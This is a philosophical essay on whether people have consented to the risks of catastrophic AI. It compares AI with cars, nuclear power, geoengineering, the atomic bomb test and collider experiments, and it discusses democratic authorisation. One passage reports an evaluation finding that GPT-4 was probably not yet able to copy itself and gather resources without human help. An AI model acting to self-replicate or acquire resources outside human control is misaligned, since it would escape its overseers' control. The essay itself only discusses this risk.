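Better data would not remove the main difficulty, which is that people's behaviour has many causes. Starr observed that Americans took to cars as driving became safer, and that the risk levelled off near the risk of dying from disease. He thought this probably represented "a true societal judgement" about acceptable risk. Otway and Cohen reply that while car use grew about sevenfold, disposable income grew about fourfold, so perhaps people drove more because they could afford cars. They also point out that people act on the risks they perceive, and accident records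 don't show those perceptions. A man who took up smoking in 1935 may have had no idea that it could give him cancer, so his habit is poor evidence that he accepted that risk.

People can put up with a risk without accepting it, just as they can receive a benefit without accepting it. A nurse may drive to work only because the last bus leaves before her shift ends. Even if she would vote tomorrow for slower traffic, her journey looks the same in an accident record as that of a man who drives for pleasure.

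### Asking people what they accept

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr assumed society had reached an "essentially optimum" balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. In 1978 these three psychologists and two colleagues, with Baruch Fischhoff as lead author, published a study that tested this assumption by asking people directly. Their 76 participants came from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and included members' husbands. They rated 30 activities and technologies, among them bicycles, food colouring, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power, and said whether the present risk of each was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be.

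Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) report in *What makes risk acceptable?* that half of participants' judgments were that something should be safer, 40% were that the present risk was acceptable, and 10% were that it could be higher. The participants lived with technologies such as cars and electric lights every day, but an observer who watched them use these could not have told which risks they thought too high.

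The League's members were unusually liberal and environmentally minded, so they may have been harder to satisfy than most Americans. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 people recruited online, participants judged the risk acceptable in about 66% of their answers and said it should be lower in only 26%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is probably because many of the risks really had fallen, though the difference between the samples may also have contributed.

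The newer result is better for the defender, but it still shows that people can use a technology without accepting its risks. Most of the participants in 2013 presumably travelled by car, yet one group thought, on average, that cars would have to be nearly eight times safer to be acceptable, and the other group thought nearly five times.

In these studies, "acceptable" meant that making something safer would not be worth the cost. The researchers compared judging this to voting on laws about nuclear power or handguns. Someone can think that air travel is safe enough in this sense and still have a complaint against an airline that kills her husband, because she has approved of a level of safety without waiving any claim.

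People's opinion of one technology is also a poor guide to their opinion of another. In the surveys described in *Rating the Risks*, League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items. They saw its dangers as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and catastrophic, but they rated other electric power as much less dreadful. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous. An official study had estimated that even the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly, and that it had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year.

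What people have accepted depends on what they believe. The respondents may have been badly wrong about reactors, and experts in the same surveys ranked the risk of nuclear power much lower, but someone who dreads reactors doesn't accept them just because they are safer than she thinks. She may well use electricity from one, since the same socket delivers power from every source. If using that electricity doesn't show that she accepts the reactor, it can hardly show that she accepts a risk from AI.

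Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* calls an acceptable level of risk perhaps the most widely sought quantity in the management of hazardous technologies. But Slovic and colleagues found that acceptance depends on much more than the chance of death, including how familiar a hazard is, whether people can control it, how fairly its risks are distributed and whether it could kill many people at once. AI developers therefore cannot show that a risk is acceptable just by showing that it falls below a single level. People would judge a chance of human extinction differently from an equal chance of dying on a car journey.

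### Consent to a dimmer sun

Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This is a form of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change. Häggström considers it perhaps the closest comparison to superhuman AI in the literature on consent, because it could affect virtually everyone on Earth. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), Wong examines three ways people might consent to it.

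Wong thinks explicit consent is practically impossible for a project that affects the whole world and people not yet born, because it would mean asking everyone affected. Even people who could be asked might be unable to give valid consent, since scientists don't know all the effects and nobody can opt out of changes to the climate.

Requiring informed consent to technological risks would also give each person affected a veto. In medicine, that is the purpose of informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* observes that a single non-expert patient may refuse some interventions against the will of many expert physicians. But she stops only her own operation, whereas one householder with a veto over a new airport could stop everyone else from using it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore argued in 2006 that informed consent doesn't suit large engineering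 projects. He thinks a procedure that gives the people affected no veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

The veto problem is a good reason to doubt that every risk needs the explicit consent of everyone exposed to it, but it gives no reason to think that people have consented in some other way. A builder who can't get a signature from everyone in a town may still have a good case for building, but that case doesn't show that everyone in the town has consented.

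A defender of the argument about AI needs implied consent, which Wong describes as consent that we infer from what people did in a sufficiently similar situation. People who have already endorsed one technology may count as consenting to another that is about as risky. On this view, a society that has accepted cars, aircraft and reactors has shown how much danger from technology it regards as normal, and AI developers need only stay within that level.

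In 1982 the philosopher Douglas MacLean discussed a version of this idea that he called implicit consent, in which people's market choices are taken to reveal what risks they accept. Starr had used miners' wages in this way, because miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. But Otway and Cohen point out that he treated the entire wage as payment for risk, whereas hazard accounts for at most about a tenth of industrial wages. Wong, drawing on MacLean, raises a more basic doubt about whether the values that guide people in a market also apply outside it. For example, a miner's choice to take extra pay for working on a dangerous seam does not show that he would accept money to let a stranger endanger his daughter.

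The comparison also requires a way to tell whether two technologies are similarly risky. Wong argues that such judgments are questionable even when we know the probabilities, and that for geoengineering we often don't. Anyone who claims to have the right measure could then announce what the public had consented to, without asking them. For catastrophic AI, it is hard even to find a comparable technology. Nuclear weapons are probably the closest, but most people have had no chance to refuse to live under them, so the fact that they do hardly shows that they endorse the risk.

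Hypothetical consent is what people *would* agree to under certain conditions. Decker relies on something like it when he says that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, which he thinks only artificial general intelligence could plausibly bring. He may be right about many of them, but someone who would accept a 1% risk for a longer life might refuse a 20% risk, and no company can promise immortality in either case. Wong also notes that hypothetical consent seems redundant in general if good reasons are what would persuade people to agree, because those reasons can justify the project by themselves.

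Wong criticises people who insist on explicit consent without considering the alternatives. Some critics call geoengineering undemocratic because people can't decide on it directly. Wong thinks they are assuming a participatory ideal of democracy, in which a decision is legitimate only if those subject to it can take part in making it. Supporters of representative democracy might think it enough that people would consent to the institutions that decide. Wong therefore calls it "an unwarranted leap" to conclude that people who can't decide on a project directly can't consent to it.

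This criticism is fair, but it helps the defender less than it might seem to. Wong separates the legitimacy of a decision from the moral justification we owe each person on whom we impose a serious risk, and he concentrates on legitimacy. The argument about AI concerns what we owe each person, because its conclusion is that developers don't *wrong* the nurse. Her government might reach a legitimate decision with only her implied or hypothetical consent, but she could still have a complaint against a company that endangered her.

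Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute, and that others may override a refusal from the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. This is plausible in some cases. A country that had burned a large share of the world's coal would be in a poor position to tell people on a sinking island that they may not cool the planet.

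The nurse didn't cause the diseases that AI might cure, so this principle gives a developer no reason to override her if she refuses the risks of AI. It applies better to AI companies. If they are the main contributors to a dangerous race, they are in a poor position to refuse limits on it.

### Why other people may drive

A simpler explanation of why the nurse may drive past the cyclist is that each imposes a small risk on the other as part of an arrangement that benefits them both. The cyclist travels by taxi when it rains and has parcels delivered by van, so other drivers impose similar risks for his sake. He and the nurse are both better off in a town with motor traffic than in one without it, and speed limits and driving tests keep the danger down.

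This explains why a careful driver doesn't need a pedestrian's consent to the risk she imposes on him. She doesn't seem to wrong him even if he campaigns against cars and has told the whole town that he refuses the risk. Nor does she seem to wrong a six-year-old on the pavement, who is too young to consent. A drunk driver wrongs both of them, because drunk driving isn't part of any arrangement that benefits them.

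The explanation doesn't excuse every risk people live with. A family beside a coal-fired power station may breathe its smoke while customers fifty miles away get most of the electricity. Unless the family receives something in return, such as better filters or compensation, it seems to have a fair complaint. Allowing for such complaints is an advantage of the explanation, since people in 1978 thought many of the risks around them were too high, and they may often have been right.

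So we don't have to choose between accepting tacit consent and giving up cars. But a defender could drop the appeal to consent and argue that AI is part of a mutually beneficial arrangement too. This is convincing for many uses of AI. If a hospital's software misses fewer tumours than its doctors did, every patient faces a small risk from its mistakes and benefits from its greater accuracy.

The risk of catastrophe is harder to fit in, because the nurse doesn't do anything to AI engineers that is remotely as dangerous as what they may be doing to her. A defender can't solve this by answering that the engineers would die as well. The driver in Häggström's taxi would also die if he failed to clear the rising bridge, which makes him sincere but doesn't give his passengers any say or any similar power over him.

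The gamble could still be good for everyone. If the nurse's six-year-old son can expect to live another 80 years, a 2% risk of dying now would reduce his life expectancy by 1.6 years, so he would gain overall if AI added two years to his life. At a 20% risk, AI would have to add more than 20 years (0.8 × 100 = 80). A man of 80 who expects to live eight more years would need only two extra years to make up for a 20% risk, so the same gamble could be good for him and very bad for the boy.

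These sums omit much, including how much each of them cares about everyone else who would die. But they suggest that Decker's comparison could hold if the risk were small enough and the benefits reached everyone. If the risk were one in a million, either of them would struggle to object on his own behalf. Häggström puts the present risk in double-digit percentages, and at that level AI would have to be extraordinarily beneficial, to the young as well as the old, for the comparison with ordinary traffic to hold.

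People can also correct their mistakes about traffic, as when a town puts in traffic lights after three deaths at a junction, but nobody would be left to correct mistakes after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

### Three in a million

Even a very small chance of killing everyone differs from the risk of a car journey because it exposes far more people. Häggström multiplies a one-in-a-million risk by the world's eight billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths. That figure is an average over many imagined gambles, in each of which either everyone or nobody dies.

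*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million. By his account, the calculated chance was slightly lower.

There seems to have been no such calculation. Kent points out that the physicists' report gave strong arguments against the danger but did not estimate its probability. In 2000 Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Still, Kent infers that Compton regarded three in a million as about the highest acceptable risk in wartime. With today's population, that risk would mean 24,000 expected deaths.

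Kent notes that readers of the 1959 interview don't seem to have been very worried by the figure. Their calm is weak evidence that they accepted the risk, since the test had taken place fourteen years earlier and they knew the sky hadn't caught fire. Because the test was secret, only a few scientists and officials had a say in the decision in July 1945.

The second case was much less secret. Around 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in a new collider. Some people feared that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the whole Earth into strange matter. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and that the Moon and the stars have survived them. They used this evidence to calculate upper limits on the risk.

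One group's main upper limit on the risk of catastrophe was two in a hundred million over the collider's ten-year life. With six billion people alive, that meant up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit meant up to 60,000. Kent stresses that these were upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk was zero if current physics is right. He objected to treating the limits as reassuring in themselves. One of the groups wrote in an early draft that a limit of around one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after he criticised it.

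Some physicists rejected the multiplication. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel for the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply so small a probability by the world's population. Häggström is cautious about it because tiny probabilities of enormous losses lead to well-known puzzles, and he doesn't think the figure of 8,000 deaths settles the matter alone. Kent defends it, and is sure the collider would not have got permission if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number, because people generally prefer to avoid large gambles.

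Kent also considers the view that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks we already face. The chance that an asteroid ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth is about one in a hundred million a year. This would be a very strict test for AI, since a 2% risk is two million times greater. Even a risk that passed the test would need some other justification, just as a man's high risk of sudden death from a weak heart doesn't permit his neighbour to add a small risk of his own.

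Kent is most troubled by who made these decisions. Physicists and administrators chose the collider's safety standard, although they had no special knowledge of what the public would accept. He proposes that people agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it. He admits that strict limits might delay or prevent some interesting research, but he doesn't think anyone is entitled to assume that every interesting experiment must go ahead.

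Häggström sees the same pattern in AI. OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4 said the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help. Like the physicists' report on the bomb, it called for further research, but in both cases the people in charge went ahead.

### Asking the passengers

Häggström thinks Sam Altman has even more reason to hold back than the taxi driver at the bridge, partly because nobody knows the odds for a new AI model and far more lives are at stake. The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, as Häggström partly acknowledges, because a useful model could do much more good than saving five minutes. If one passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital were on the other side, the passengers might tell the driver to jump. But the decision would still be theirs, and they would need to know roughly how likely he was to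 make it.

People asked to consent to the release of one new model would also need to know how many releases there would be. If each carried an independent 2% risk of human extinction, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases. To keep the total risk of those 35 below 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%, or one chance in 1,700. The total would be lower if the risks are not independent, and they may not be, since one model's safety is some evidence that a similar model will be safe. Even then, people would need to know about the other releases to understand the risk they were accepting.

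Häggström's answer to the veto problem is democratic consent, given through elections. He thinks companies would need this consent even if there were no danger of extinction, because their success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

National elections would leave out most of the people at risk. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith argues that a large representative sample of people could, at least in principle, give global democratic authorisation for geoengineering. Her research in Australia indicated that Australians would refuse it for schemes that reflect sunlight. She concludes that if the rest of the world would answer similarly, no single actor may go ahead.

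The same could be done for frontier AI. Several thousand people, drawn at random from the whole world, would hear the evidence and vote. A fisherman in Peru would be as likely to be chosen as an engineer in California. Because they could vote no, the result would be far better evidence of what people accept than their use of electricity.

But if the sample approved the risk, the nurse would probably not have been in it, and she might disagree with the result. She would then be in the position Hansson describes, without a right to opt out. It would be more accurate to say that a fair procedure had authorised the risk than that she had consented to it. She might have good reason to respect the result, as she respects an election her candidate loses, but that reason would be the fairness of the procedure, not anything she did at home or at work.

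Hansson also objects that informed consent in engineering only lets people accept or refuse a plan that somebody else has already made, when they should help decide what the alternatives are. The same objection applies to votes. The taxi driver asks his passengers only whether he should jump the bridge, when one of them might reasonably suggest waiting five minutes for the ship to pass.
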